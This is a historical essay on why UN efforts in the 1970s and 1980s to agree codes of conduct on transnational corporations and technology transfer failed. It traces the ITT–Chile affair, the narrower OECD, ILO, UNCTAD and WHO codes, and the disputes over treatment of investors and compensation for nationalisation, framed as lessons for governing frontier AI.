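# Why the UN failed to regulate transnational corporations and technology transfer, and lessons for AI

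## Transnational corporations, the country groups and the UN before 1977

From the 1970s to the 1990s, governments at the United Nations tried to agree on two sets of global rules for business. One was a code of conduct on transnational corporations, which are firms that control productive assets in two or more countries. The other was a code of conduct on the transfer of technology, meant to govern the terms on which companies sell their inventions and skills to buyers abroad, mainly in developing countries. Negotiators produced long drafts of both, but governments adopted neither.

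Governments, researchers and companies now propose similar ideas for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Again, a handful of firms in a few countries own something that much of the world wants. Some of the proposals deal with how those firms behave, and others with sharing what they own. Learning from the two UN codes requires knowing why they failed. Part of the reason is that the main groups of countries had already fixed on what they wanted before drafting of the corporate code began in 1977.

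### Firms, technology and codes

A transnational corporation usually acquires its foreign factories, mines or plantations through foreign direct investment, meaning investment that gives a firm lasting control over a business in another country. Buying a few foreign shares for the dividend does not count. The country where the firm has its headquarters is its home country, and any other country where it operates is a host country. In the 1970s, the United States was both on a large scale, while most developing countries were almost exclusively hosts.

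UN officials at first wrote of "multinational" corporations, but delegates negotiated a change to "transnational". Sauvant (2015), who joined the UN in 1973, later helped to service the talks and interviewed many of the negotiators, explains the change in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*. Delegates objected that "multinational" suggested owners from many nations, when in nearly every case the owners came from one. They also wanted to avoid confusion with the jointly owned firms that the Andean countries were planning under that label. The socialist countries preferred "corporation" to "enterprise" because their state firms had no corporate form and so, on their reading, would fall outside the definition.

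Technology transfer covers legal permissions and knowledge as well as machines. A company may hold a patent, a legal right to stop others from using an invention for a number of years, and sell a licence, which is permission to use the invention on stated terms. It may also sell know-how, the unpatented practical knowledge without which a patented process may not work well. Sellers often attach conditions. A contract may forbid the buyer to export the finished product, for example. Negotiators called such a term a restrictive practice.

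A code can be a treaty or a voluntary code. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, which must then enforce it on firms through their own laws. A voluntary code recommends conduct to firms or governments and carries no legal penalty. However, Sauvant notes that lawyers disagree about whether a UN resolution with very wide support can help to form customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. A government that disliked a text therefore had some reason to resist it even when it was only a recommendation.

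The UN aimed to adopt the corporate code by consensus, meaning without a vote and with no delegation objecting. Disputed wording appeared in the draft in square brackets, often beside a rival version, so the amount of bracketed text roughly indicates how far apart the delegations were.

### ITT and Chile

The International Telephone and Telegraph Company (ITT) was an American firm with about $150 million invested in Chile. *ITT in Chile* reports that it ran the Chilean Telephone Company, one of its biggest earners abroad, and had interests in hotels and telephone equipment. In September 1970 the socialist Salvador Allende won the most votes in Chile's presidential election but not a majority, so the Chilean Congress had to choose the president. ITT's managers feared that Allende would take the company's property and tried to keep him out of office. Articles collected in *Chile* describe the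 company's offers to the CIA and to the office of Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser. Allende still took office in November, and in September 1971 his government took over the telephone company.

Internal ITT memoranda about this leaked in early 1972, and a US Senate subcommittee later subpoenaed three volumes of the firm's correspondence. New York bankers, however, told the senators that ITT had not contacted them and that they had put no economic pressure on Chile.

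Chile brought the subject to the UN within months of the leak. Its delegate introduced a draft resolution on multinational corporations in July 1972, according to the record of the UN Economic and Social Council's *1832nd meeting* (1972). That month the Council unanimously adopted a resolution asking the Secretary-General to appoint a "group of eminent persons" to study these firms and recommend international action.

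Allende addressed the General Assembly on 4 December 1972. In *Enough — no more dependence!*, Allende (1972) argued that imperialism and underdevelopment sustained each other. He accused ITT of "trying to provoke a civil war in my country" (quoted in Buitrago, *50 years ago*). Reuters (1972) reported his complaint that such corporations answered to no institution representing the collective interest. Sauvant calls the ITT affair the trigger for UN action and credits the speech with rousing governments to act. The first claim fits the dates better, because the Council had acted more than four months before Allende spoke. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, and Sauvant counts ITT's interference among the contributing causes. After the coup, few developing countries doubted that a foreign firm could threaten a government.

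Complaints about technology reached the UN separately. At the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in Santiago in the spring of 1972, delegates argued about an international code on the terms of technology transfer. Developing countries negotiated as the Group of 77, which by then had 96 members, and the Western industrial countries as Group B. According to the STEPS Centre's *UNCTAD-III, Santiago*, the United States rejected the idea that rich countries should give their firms incentives to speed up transfers, and Britain called a proposed technology bank nonsense. The Group of 77 was split between governments that wanted more trade and aid and those that blamed imperialism for the gap between rich and poor.

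### The Group of Eminent Persons

The Secretary-General appointed twenty people, with L. K. Jha, a former governor of India's central bank, as chairman. They included a US senator, the chairman of the Cummins Engine Company, the head of Algeria's state oil company, a Soviet economist and a Chilean diplomat. They heard some fifty witnesses, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the presidents of Fiat and Royal Dutch Petroleum. The hearings opened in New York on 11 September 1973, the day of the coup in Chile.

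The Group submitted its report, the United Nations' *The Impact of Multinational Corporations on Development and on International Relations* (1974), to the Secretary-General that May. It defined a multinational corporation as any enterprise that owned or controlled production or services outside its base country, including co-operatives and state-owned entities. The members had meant not to name individual companies but made an exception for ITT, whose conduct in Chile they condemned. They urged host countries to punish political subversion under their own laws, and home countries to consider refusing investment insurance to offending firms, as had happened to ITT, which had claimed $92 million for its losses in Chile.

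The Group looked for middle positions on most of the economic questions. It said host countries should treat foreign affiliates as they treated local firms, unless the national interest required an exception, and a government that nationalised a company should pay fair and adequate compensation. It found it harder to say who should settle disputes over the amount. The Group thought international arbitration could be a good method if both parties agreed to it, but noted that some host countries, rich and poor, objected on principle because they held that only a country's own courts could rule on property inside it. Nine members attached comments of their own, a few of them critical, but all twenty agreed that the UN should have a commission to discuss these firms and a research centre to serve it.

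They thought a treaty with sanctions was a suitable long-term goal but premature. The Secretary-General proposed that, in the meantime, the new commission work out recommendations amounting to "a code of conduct for Governments and multinational corporations", under which both would have duties.

### Oil and the New International Economic Order

By then, developing countries had asked the General Assembly for a more one-sided programme, and they had done so with unusual confidence. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) had forced up the price of oil in 1973, and nationalisations of foreign property were at their peak. Producers of other raw materials thought they might form cartels too, and the economist Fred Bergsten warned American readers in 1974 that the threat of "many OPECs" was real. The article *Corporations at the United Nations* links anxiety over the oil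 crisis to northern governments' willingness to discuss the programme at all.

That programme was the New International Economic Order, a plan for economic reform that the Assembly adopted on 1 May 1974 in two resolutions, a Declaration and a Programme of Action. The Declaration, *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 3201 (S-VI)* (1974), stated that developing countries had 70 per cent of the world's people and 30 per cent of its income. It claimed for every state "full permanent sovereignty" over its resources and economic activities, including the right to nationalise. The Programme of Action called for both codes.

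The code on corporations was meant to stop firms from interfering in the affairs of host countries or collaborating with racist regimes. It was also meant to end restrictive business practices, bring firms into line with national development plans, regulate the profits they sent home and encourage them to reinvest the rest. Governments could use it to reopen old contracts. The code on technology was meant to suit the "needs and conditions prevalent in developing countries". Neither request mentioned how a host government should treat a foreign firm. The Assembly adopted the two resolutions without a vote, though some developed countries registered strong reservations.

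Seven months later, states expressed their reservations in a vote on the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States. President Luis Echeverría of Mexico had proposed the Charter in 1972, and a working group of forty states had spent four sessions on the draft. The difficulty was Article 2, which let a state regulate foreign investment by its own laws and priorities and said that nobody could compel it to grant foreign investors preferential treatment. A state could also nationalise foreign property if it paid "appropriate" compensation, taking into account whatever circumstances it considered pertinent. If the owner disputed the amount, the nationalising state's courts would decide under domestic law, unless all the states concerned freely agreed on other peaceful means.

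The General Assembly adopted the Charter on 12 December 1974 by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg voted against it, and Austria, Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain abstained (Department of State Bulletin, 1975). Senator Charles Percy, who had questioned ITT's executives about Chile, explained the American vote. He said that Washington supported the idea of a charter and much of the text, but objected to the endorsement of producer cartels, the linking of commodity prices to an index, and investment clauses that did not fully respect agreements and international obligations. The United States had backed a proposal to continue negotiating for another year, but the majority in committee rejected it by 81 votes to 20 and voted down a long series of Western amendments.

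Percy warned that the Charter would be meaningless without countries "whose numbers may be small but whose significance" in the world economy was plain. He had a point. The sixteen countries that withheld their support were home to most of the world's transnational corporations. Developing countries could win any UN vote on the subject, but they could not make those governments regulate their firms, so a code needed those governments' consent to change how the firms behaved.

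### The Commission and the Centre

In August 1974, between the New International Economic Order resolutions and the Charter, the Economic and Social Council approved the creation of the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations, a research and support body. In December it set up the Commission on Transnational Corporations, which the Centre would serve. The Eminent Persons had wanted a commission of individuals chosen for their expertise, partly because business would talk more freely to a non-governmental body, and the Secretary-General had agreed. The Council chose government representatives instead, so diplomats who spoke for their countries, and through them for their blocs, would draft any code.

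The Commission first met in March 1975 and made a code of conduct its highest priority. The Centre opened on 1 November that year. Its job was to serve every group of countries with research, and to advise governments that had to bargain with foreign firms. Sauvant, who worked there, describes its approach as balanced. He concedes, though, that many of the staff sympathised with the developing countries and that outsiders judged the whole enterprise by the hostile speeches in the Commission.

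### What each bloc wanted

Developing countries had almost no firms abroad to protect. Sauvant puts their share of the world's outward direct investment at about 2 per cent, or an average of little more than $1 billion a year, in 1980–85, when the talks were well under way. International rules on the treatment of investors would have constrained these countries without giving them anything they could use in return. Many had been independent for only a decade or two. At Dakar in 1975, a group of them declared that economic emancipation required them to "recover and control their natural resources and wealth" (quoted in Magallona, *The New International Economic Order*). So they wanted international standards for the conduct of firms, while keeping the freedom to regulate those firms as they saw fit.

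These governments treated foreign investors less harshly than their speeches suggested. Any of them could have barred foreign investment, but Sauvant points out that they kept allowing it. Most seem to have wanted it on better terms.

The Western countries, by contrast, wanted to protect investors. They were the main homes of transnational corporations and also the main hosts, but they already had rules for investment among themselves. As members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), they had a 1961 code on capital movements and, from 1976, voluntary Guidelines for the firms. They also had older commercial treaties and courts they trusted. They worried about investment in developing countries, where they feared nationalisation and biased courts. Bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors, dated only from 1959.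 There were 131 by 1980, but most were weak, and the United States had barely begun to sign any. The World Bank's arbitration centre for investment disputes had been available since 1966 but received its first case only in 1972.

That left customary law, which Western governments said required "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation for nationalised property. They saw the Charter as an attempt to replace that standard with "appropriate" compensation, as interpreted by local courts. A UN code could counter this if it included treatment provisions, the clauses on how host governments must treat foreign firms.

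A second motive was that transnational corporations also faced loud criticism in the West, where trade unions feared that they would move jobs abroad. A code that all countries supported would have given the firms a certificate of good conduct. Juergen Kuehn, who later negotiated for West Germany, told Sauvant that the aim had been to "tame" the corporations by legal means, though this aim faded as the talks went on.

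The socialist countries, which negotiated at UNCTAD as Group D, had little money at stake, because virtually none of them admitted foreign direct investment and they had very little of their own abroad. Klaus Sahlgren, the Finn who was the Centre's first director, said they regarded transnational corporations as "poisonous flowers on the dung-heap of a dying capitalism". They backed the developing countries and enjoyed embarrassing the West. Their one firm demand was that the code not cover their own state enterprises abroad, which they said were already under government control. Western delegations replied that a state-owned firm competing in foreign markets was a transnational corporation like any other, and the Eminent Persons' definition supported this view.

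Sauvant thinks these positions could in principle have been reconciled, because developed and developing countries both had reasons to want a code. The bargain would have exchanged standards for firms for standards for governments. Kuehn was more doubtful and wrote in 1984 that effective worldwide rules for protecting investment might remain a utopia forever. The bargain seems to have been weak because neither side needed it badly. A developing country could already regulate the firms on its own territory, and a Western country that wanted more protection could seek it in bilateral treaties.

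### Kissinger's offer

The United States proposed the bargain in September 1975, at a special session of the General Assembly on development. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the American ambassador to the UN, read out an address by Kissinger, who was by then Secretary of State. Much of the address, *Global Consensus and Economic Development* (Kissinger, 1975), dealt with loans, trade and food. On corporations, it proposed "balanced principles" that would apply to both firms and governments.

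The United States made substantial concessions. Kissinger accepted that countries were entitled to regulate transnational enterprises within their borders. He said the firms had to obey local law, refrain from unlawful interference in domestic politics, take account of national development priorities, and hire or train local people. The promise about politics was a significant one for an American Secretary of State to make after Chile. He also offered to help prepare guidelines for technology transfer, but the word "guidelines" implied advice to companies, not the mandatory code that the Group of 77 wanted.

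In return, host governments were to treat the firms equitably, without discrimination among them, and "in accordance with international law". They were to honour their contracts and use the World Bank's centre and other third parties to settle important disputes. The same standards would apply to state-owned and private firms.

The offer looks less balanced than its title when compared with article 2 of the Charter. Nine months earlier, the developing countries had voted that their own courts should decide what they owed a foreign owner, and Kissinger was now asking them to accept international law and outside arbitration instead. The socialist countries found the clause on state-owned firms just as unwelcome. The United States, however, considered the Charter unbalanced and believed the new principles only restated obligations that had never lapsed.

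Kissinger also attacked the oil exporters, whose success had given the Group of 77 its confidence. He argued that their "arbitrary, monopolistic price increase" had been the decade's worst blow to development, and had cost the poorer countries more than all the aid they received. He complained that nations with very different economic interests had joined in a bloc that often sacrificed those interests to solidarity. His argument was self-serving, but he had identified a real weakness. Only a few members of the Group of 77 had oil to sell. The rest had to buy it at the new price, yet their strength in the negotiations depended on their alliance with the exporters.

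The UN General Assembly did not give up its earlier texts. *Development and international economic co-operation* (1975), the resolution that closed the session, began by recalling the New International Economic Order and the Charter. In March 1976, at the second meeting of the Commission on Transnational Corporations, members agreed to seek "effective international arrangements" that would promote the firms' contribution to development while controlling their negative effects. They also set up an intergovernmental working group to write the code. The Assembly had asked in 1974 for a code *for* transnational corporations, but the working group was told to write a code *on* them, which left open whether governments would also have duties under it.

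## The narrower codes that governments did agree, 1976 to 1981

Three months after the Commission on Transnational Corporations set up its working group, and before the group had met, the Western countries adopted their own code. Over the next five years governments agreed on three more texts about business conduct, covering labour, competition and the marketing of baby milk. All four were voluntary for companies, and each covered fewer subjects or fewer countries than the code the UN was trying to write. None took much longer than a year and a half to negotiate.

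### What each side got

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises were part of a Declaration that ministers adopted in Paris on 21 June 1976. They recommended good practice on disclosure of information, competition, finance, taxation, employment and industrial relations, and science and technology. In the same package, governments made commitments to firms. The most important was national treatment, under which a member country would treat a foreign-owned firm no less favourably than a domestic one in a similar situation. Sauvant thinks the Declaration was possible only because of this exchange. Hajduk's *A Code to Bind Them All* describes the same bargain, in which firms accepted minimum ethical standards and governments accepted duties that favoured investment.

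Kissinger had offered the UN a similar trade nine months earlier. It was easier to make inside the OECD because most of the larger members were both home and host countries, so a government that promised to treat foreign firms well gained the same promise for its own firms abroad. *Keeping Corporations in Check* (Bofinger 2023), which traces the drafting through the OECD's archives, dates the responsible committee's first meeting to March 1975, some fifteen months before ministers adopted the text. *National Treatment for Multinational Enterprises* (Nisser and Wallace) describes difficult talks lasting more than 18 months. American delegates, for example, feared that detailed disclosure would make firms less competitive or help foreign tax authorities. The compromise weakened the guideline by letting each company decide how to break down its figures by region. Turkey, which Bofinger describes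 as a developing country, did not take part in the Declaration.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which employers and trade unions sit alongside governments. In 1969 an international union federation pressed it to act on multinational companies, but a meeting of experts in 1972 could agree only on further study. In May 1976, when the OECD text was almost finished, an ILO advisory meeting decided to draft a declaration. A small group of government, employer and union members met three times in early 1977, and the ILO's Governing Body adopted the Tripartite Declaration of Principles concerning Multinational Enterprises and Social Policy that November. The declaration covered employment, training, working conditions and industrial relations, and made recommendations to governments and unions as well as firms.

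It is less clear what each side traded to agree the ILO text. Unions gained standards that applied outside the rich countries, while employers kept them voluntary. Developing countries got a mention of the New International Economic Order in the statement of aims, which otherwise repeated the OECD's wording exactly. Bofinger reads this as a compromise with the Western governments. Both texts also deliberately omitted a legal definition of a multinational enterprise and covered firms under any kind of ownership, which avoided a dispute over state-owned firms that the UN negotiators would have to face.

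The third text came from UNCTAD and dealt with restrictive business practices in general, including cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position, rather than only clauses in technology contracts. A UN conference negotiated the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles and Rules, usually called the Set, in November and December 1979 and again in April 1980. The General Assembly adopted it in December 1980 as a recommendation to governments and firms. UNCTAD was negotiating its technology code at the same time, and the two subjects overlapped.

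Developing countries wanted to use the Set to control practices by transnational corporations that harmed their trade. Western governments hoped it would spread their own idea of competition policy and help break up state monopolies in developing countries, which kept Western exporters out. Both sides could therefore accept the same rules without giving up much.

The World Health Organization (WHO) took on the narrowest subject, the marketing of baby milk. Campaigners blamed companies such as Nestlé for infant deaths in poor countries, where many mothers had only unsafe water to mix with powdered milk, and in 1977 they began a boycott of Nestlé. In October 1979 the WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, brought governments, companies and campaigners together in Geneva, and the meeting called for a code. On 21 May 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted the International Code of Marketing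 of Breast-milk Substitutes by 118 votes to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining. Under the code, companies should not advertise baby milk to the public or give mothers free samples. The United States voted against it. The Reagan administration objected to the WHO regulating commerce and said that the limits on advertising conflicted with American law.

Supporters of the WHO code gave up legal force to win votes. The Assembly had the power to pass binding regulations, but the WHO's executive board proposed a recommendation that each government would apply in its own way. Companies could also go on selling the product. Host governments promised investors nothing in return, so the argument over treatment provisions never arose. Public anger about one product seems to have brought about agreement, as an exchange of concessions did at the OECD.

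### Who can bring a complaint

Nobody can fine a company for breaking any of these codes. Their effect has depended on what happens when someone alleges a breach, and the OECD's arrangements for handling such complaints have been the most active. IHRB's *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), an essay adapted from Sauvant's longer study, attributes much of this to the access that unions had from the start.

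Under the original procedure, a member government could require the OECD's investment committee to discuss a problem. The unions' official advisory body at the OECD, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), and its business counterpart could also raise problems, but the committee could decline to discuss them. The committee could not rule on an individual firm and could only use the facts as an illustration when clarifying what the relevant guideline meant. TUAC submitted 11 cases in 1977, at the first opportunity, and governments submitted two. By the end of 1999, the committee had received 30 requests for clarification, 19 from unions and 11 from governments.

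The best-known early case involved Badger, an American company in the Raytheon group, which decided at the end of 1976 to close its Belgian subsidiary. The staff received dismissal letters in January 1977. Belgian law entitled them to compensation, but the company refused to pay the full amount. The Belgian government took the matter to the OECD committee, which declined to intervene in the dispute but strongly hinted in a general statement that the parent company ought to pay. Badger then reached a settlement, paid additional compensation and gave some of the workers jobs at its Dutch subsidiary. That June, *The Economist* wrote that the Guidelines were "being given some real effect".

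Bofinger points out that Badger could have ignored the committee without legal penalty. The case was also unusually favourable to the workers because Belgian law already required the payment, the Belgian government took up their claim, and the parent company's home country belonged to the OECD. The Guidelines helped a government press a foreign parent company to meet an obligation under national law. They gave less help to workers in a developing country whose government had no seat on the committee.

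Later revisions opened the procedure to non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and individuals, who have been able to bring cases since 2000. Each adhering country must now have a National Contact Point, a government office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. Sauvant and TUAC's *Fifty years of the OECD Guidelines* (2026) dates these offices to 1979, while the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) dates the system to 1984 and the formal complaints procedure to 2000. A contact point first decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers mediation and closes the case with a public statement, which may include recommendations. Some offices also state whether the firm breached the Guidelines. A complaint can concern a company operating in or from an adhering country, so the harm may have occurred almost anywhere.

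Sauvant counted around 300 cases between 2000 and 2013, almost all from NGOs and unions. The OECD's *The business case for engaging with the National Contact Points* reports more than 700 since 2000, handled by contact points in 52 countries. In 2025 the contact points received 120 new cases, more than double the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals brought 71 per cent of the new cases. The increase probably overstates the growth in effective complaints, because among the cases closed that year, the contact points had accepted 39 per cent of those from individuals, compared with 86 per cent of those from NGOs.

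The results are modest. A quarter of the mediations in cases closed in 2025 led to agreement, down from 73 per cent in 2023, and a concluded case took 29 months on average. In 2025, contact points checked whether companies had followed their recommendations in six earlier cases. They found full compliance in two cases and none in two, and reached no conclusion on the rest. OECD Watch's *Recommendations for the OECD and member governments on the future implementation* (2026) blames the voluntary status of the Guidelines, which lets companies leave the process without consequences. The network of NGOs also wants binding laws.

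Still, the OECD text is far stronger than it was in 1976. Governments have added chapters on the environment, bribery, consumers and human rights, and extended the standards to supply chains. Their latest revision, in 2023, strengthened the guidance on due diligence, the checks a company should make for harm linked to its business. OECD Watch's *Updated OECD Guidelines give civil society more grounds to demand corporate accountability* explains that these checks now cover a company's customers as well as its suppliers, including harm done by individual users. Voluntary standards can also enter national law. According to the IHRB essay, American legislation on minerals from conflict zones drew on OECD guidance.

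The ILO also let unions ask for interpretations, but under a stricter procedure. The officers of the relevant committee, who represented governments, employers and workers, had to agree unanimously before it could accept a request. By 1994 the ILO had received more than 50 requests and taken up only a handful, mostly because other ILO procedures suited the rest better. One successful request concerned an American-owned bank that had closed in Britain without telling the union, which it did not recognise. The ILO answered that the workers' representatives should have had notice. Bofinger found little evidence that such interpretations changed what companies did. Under the WHO code, campaigners could report breaches to companies and governments, but the WHO had no body to hear complaints.

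UNCTAD's Set has the weakest procedure for complaints. Only governments can raise a matter with its Intergovernmental Group of Experts, which meets every year. The group may not "act like a tribunal or otherwise pass judgement" on a government or firm over a specific transaction. The Group of 77 tried to change this at the first review conference, in November 1985. *RBP Review Conference Ends in Disagreement* (Raghavan, 1985) reports that the Group of 77 proposed a special committee to monitor the Set every year and stronger procedures for notifying others of restrictive practices. The Western countries refused. Their spokesman, Merv Keehn of Australia, said the committee would be "politicised" and the proposals would destroy the delicate consensus behind the Set. The conference ended without agreement.

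The Set had more influence through UNCTAD's staff, who wrote a model competition law and helped developing countries adopt their own. These countries had wanted international control of foreign firms, but they mostly received help with regulating firms at home. By 2001 about 80 countries had competition laws, some 50 of them developing or former socialist countries. Sauvant considers this the Set's main success, although he notes that privatisation and the end of central planning had made governments more interested in competition.

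### The "pre-emptive strike"

Kari Tapiola, who worked at the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations until 1978 and then ran TUAC, later described the OECD Guidelines as a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code. Sauvant applies the phrase to the ILO and UNCTAD texts as well. On this view, Western governments adopted mild standards early to relieve pressure from their trade unions, and then would accept nothing stronger at the UN.

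The dates support only part of this account. Bofinger's archival work shows that the OECD's business and union advisers were already asking about its plans for multinational companies in 1972. The OECD's executive committee agreed on the idea of guidelines in November 1973, six months before the General Assembly called for a UN code, although the Eminent Persons were by then at work. The OECD then made little progress until March 1975, when the UN Commission first met. According to TUAC's history of the Guidelines, the Group of 77's demand for a binding code put "direct pressure" on the OECD. Fear of the UN code may therefore explain why the OECD finished so quickly, but not why it began. Papers showing that Western officials planned the Guidelines as a substitute would make the case for intent much stronger, but Sauvant relies on Tapiola's description.

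The OECD Guidelines seem to have diverted union pressure from the UN to the OECD more than they relieved it, which would still have helped Western governments at the UN. The international union federation said in 1978 that it was "very dissatisfied" with how the Guidelines were working, and by 1984 union criticism had grown sharper. Union representatives continued to take part in the UN talks, but their complaints about how the Guidelines were enforced went to the OECD, and much of their effort went into bringing cases there.

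There is better evidence that the OECD text set a limit. Western governments coordinated their positions on the UN code through a contact group at the OECD, and the ILO's drafters borrowed heavily from the Guidelines. Marino Baldi, a Swiss negotiator, told Sauvant that OECD members would go further and be more precise among themselves than in a global text, where others might interpret the wording in ways they disliked. Many companies told the *Financial Times* in June 1976 that they already met the OECD standards, and BP and Shell publicly welcomed them.

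In 1981 most Western governments accepted stricter standards in a UN body. The WHO code's restrictions on advertising a legal product were far more detailed than anything in the Guidelines, and no Western European government voted against the code or abstained. The limit on what these governments would accept therefore seems to have applied more to legal force and supervision than to the content of the rules. They could accept demanding advice to firms on a narrow subject, but they kept it voluntary and, in UNCTAD, refused even a stronger monitoring committee.

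Western governments had thus endorsed standards for their firms before the talks on the corporate code had made much progress. In those talks, the Group of 77 could still offer them only better protection for their investors in developing countries.

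## Negotiating the code on transnational corporations, 1977 to 1983

The working group writing the UN's code first met on 10 January 1977. Sten Niklasson of Sweden chaired all 17 of its sessions, the last in May 1982. The group produced a draft of 71 numbered paragraphs. Governments agreed on most of the rules for companies, but on almost none of the rules for how governments should treat companies, and the Western countries would not accept one set without the other.

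### Seventeen sessions

Few delegations came prepared. Niklasson told Sauvant that many countries arrived "having but the faintest idea of the practical issues to be tackled". He thought 12 to 15 months of systematic preparation would have been enough. The bilateral investment treaties of the time were too short to offer much guidance, so delegates learned the subject while drafting the code.

Relations inside the group were good. Sahlgren, the Centre's director, remembered something close to camaraderie. When the talks stalled, Niklasson sometimes took a few key delegates to a remote Swedish castle until they found a compromise. Relations were worse in the parent Commission. Guttorm Vik, who negotiated for Norway, complained of "Young Turks" in the Group of 77 who cared more about ideology than about a reasonable bargain.

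The group began with the conduct of firms and left their treatment, and the legal status of the code, for later. Even so, it did not agree on its first five provisions until March 1980, after more than three years. In a resolution that summer, the Economic and Social Council called for an "effective, comprehensive" code before the 1981 session of the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations, whose *Report on the Sixth Session* (1980) includes the resolution's text. The resolution also made clear, as the code's title had not, that the code would include provisions on the treatment of firms and on jurisdiction, and that all its parts would form one whole.

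The talks had opened under favourable governments. Sauvant points out that parties close to the trade unions held power in West Germany, Britain and the United States in the late 1970s. By early 1981, when the group was only just reaching the hardest clauses, Margaret Thatcher had taken office in Britain and Ronald Reagan in the United States.

The group missed the 1981 deadline. Niklasson presented the draft to the Commission in Manila on 1 September 1982. According to the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations' *Report on the Eighth Session* (1982), he said that about two-thirds of the provisions had no brackets. He thought that more than half of the bracketed paragraphs needed little further effort and that only five or six issues were seriously difficult. The group had found widely supported compromises on some of these issues but lost them at the last moment.

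The printed text looks less advanced than Niklasson's count suggests. In the version that the United Nations (1983) published after four more weeks of talks, only 34 of the 71 numbered paragraphs have no rival wording, even ignoring the choice between "should" and "shall". Niklasson may have counted sub-paragraphs separately. He was right that some of the brackets were trivial. For example, delegates had still not decided whether firms should "refrain from" certain practices or "not resort to" them.

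### What the draft contained

The draft code had five paragraphs on definitions and scope, 41 on the activities of transnational corporations, 12 on their treatment, seven on cooperation between governments and six on implementation. Agreement was concentrated in the part on activities, where 29 of the 41 paragraphs had no rival wording by May 1983. Only one of the 12 paragraphs on treatment was also free of rival wording. It confirmed that a state could keep foreign firms out or limit them to certain sectors, and it imposed no duty on host governments.

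Some of the agreed rules on conduct were specific. A firm would tell a host government, on request, if another country had banned or restricted one of its products on health or safety grounds. It would publish accounts every year, normally within six months, and break them down by country or region as far as practicable. If a host government was short of foreign currency, a departing investor would respond to requests to spread the withdrawal of its capital over a limited period. Long-term contracts with governments would normally contain a review clause, which partly met the 1974 demand that governments be able to reopen old contracts. The delegates disagreed only about whose law would govern the renegotiation.

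Other rules were so loose that any firm could claim to comply. For example, firms were to "work seriously towards making a positive contribution" to a host country's development goals. Sauvant judges that the conduct rules generally went little further than the OECD Guidelines, although they added subjects such as human rights, consumers and the environment. The drafters wrote the treatment provisions in more precise legal language, and developing countries objected to the difference.

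Where another UN body had worked on a subject, the drafters tried to refer to its text. They used the ILO's declaration for labour and UNCTAD's Set for competition. One version of the paragraph on technology referred to UNCTAD's technology code, with a blank for the number and date of the resolution that would adopt it. One version of the paragraph on bribery relied on an international agreement on illicit payments that the United States had proposed. The General Assembly had received a draft of that agreement in 1979 but had not acted on it.

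### International law or international obligations

Both sides accepted that host governments should treat foreign firms equitably, but they disagreed about the standard for judging equitable treatment. One bracketed phrase in the draft read "consistent with international law", and the alternative read "consistent with their international obligations".

Developing countries used "international obligations" to mean those a government had chosen to accept, chiefly in treaties. Western countries used "international law" to include customary rules on the treatment of foreigners as well. Developing countries refused to confirm those rules, partly because they had played no part in making them. Sauvant ranks this disagreement first among the difficult points. He believes that the developing countries and most Western ones could have accepted a promise to fulfil international obligations in good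 faith. Some American officials could not accept this wording, because it would have committed a government that had signed few treaties to very little.

Latin American governments had a fuller theory, the Calvo doctrine, named after the nineteenth-century Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo. It holds that a foreign investor is entitled to the same treatment as a local one and no better. National law governs both, and national courts hear their complaints, unless the state has freely agreed otherwise. A foreign investor with a grievance therefore has no special right to go to an international tribunal.

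Negotiators disagreed about national treatment, even though the Calvo doctrine also calls for equality between foreign and local firms. Western countries regarded equality as a minimum, to which international law might add, while followers of Calvo regarded it as a maximum. Western delegates therefore wanted treatment "no less favourable" than that of domestic firms. Another version offered only "appropriate treatment", with no comparison to domestic firms.

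Delegates also argued over exceptions to national treatment. Suppose a government offers cheap loans to local shoemakers to help them compete with a large foreign-owned factory. Without exceptions, the factory could claim the same loans and the policy would fail. Developing countries wanted to keep such help for their own firms, and one bracketed passage would have allowed exceptions to protect "essential/national economic interests", a phrase broad enough to cover most policies. Marino Baldi, the Swiss chairman of the Western group, still thought a compromise on national treatment was quite possible.

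### What a nationalised mine is worth

The dispute over compensation was harder to hide with vague wording, because it was about money. The draft contained four versions of the paragraph on nationalisation. The version closest to the Charter of 1974 largely repeated its terms but replaced "appropriate" compensation with "adequate". Another version kept "appropriate". The Western version called for "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, equal to the property's fair market value as a working business and paid in money that the owner could convert and take abroad. Both sides had used the word "adequate", so the word itself evidently mattered less than who would interpret it.

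An example with invented figures shows how much the results could differ. A foreign company owns a copper mine in a developing country. The company values the shafts and machinery at $60 million in its accounts. Another mining company would pay $200 million for the whole business because the mine has twenty years of ore left. The government nationalises the mine.

Under "appropriate" compensation, a national court might start from the $60 million in the accounts and award nothing for the ore, on the ground that it already belongs to the nation. It might then deduct $30 million for past profits it considers excessive, leaving $30 million. If national law lets the government pay this in ten yearly instalments of $3 million without interest, the award is worth about $20 million on the day of nationalisation, at a discount rate of 8 per cent. The owner may also be unable to convert the money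 into dollars.

Under "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, the owner would receive $200 million without delay, in a convertible currency. Valuers would have to ignore any fall in price that the nationalisation had caused, so if rumours of it had driven the mine's market price down to $120 million, the owner would still receive $200 million.

Each side had good reason to reject the other's formula. A poor government could seldom find $200 million in foreign currency at short notice, so under the Western rule it could rarely have used its right to nationalise. The developing countries' rule set no minimum, and the state decided which circumstances counted, so a national court could have awarded anything from the full $200 million to almost nothing.

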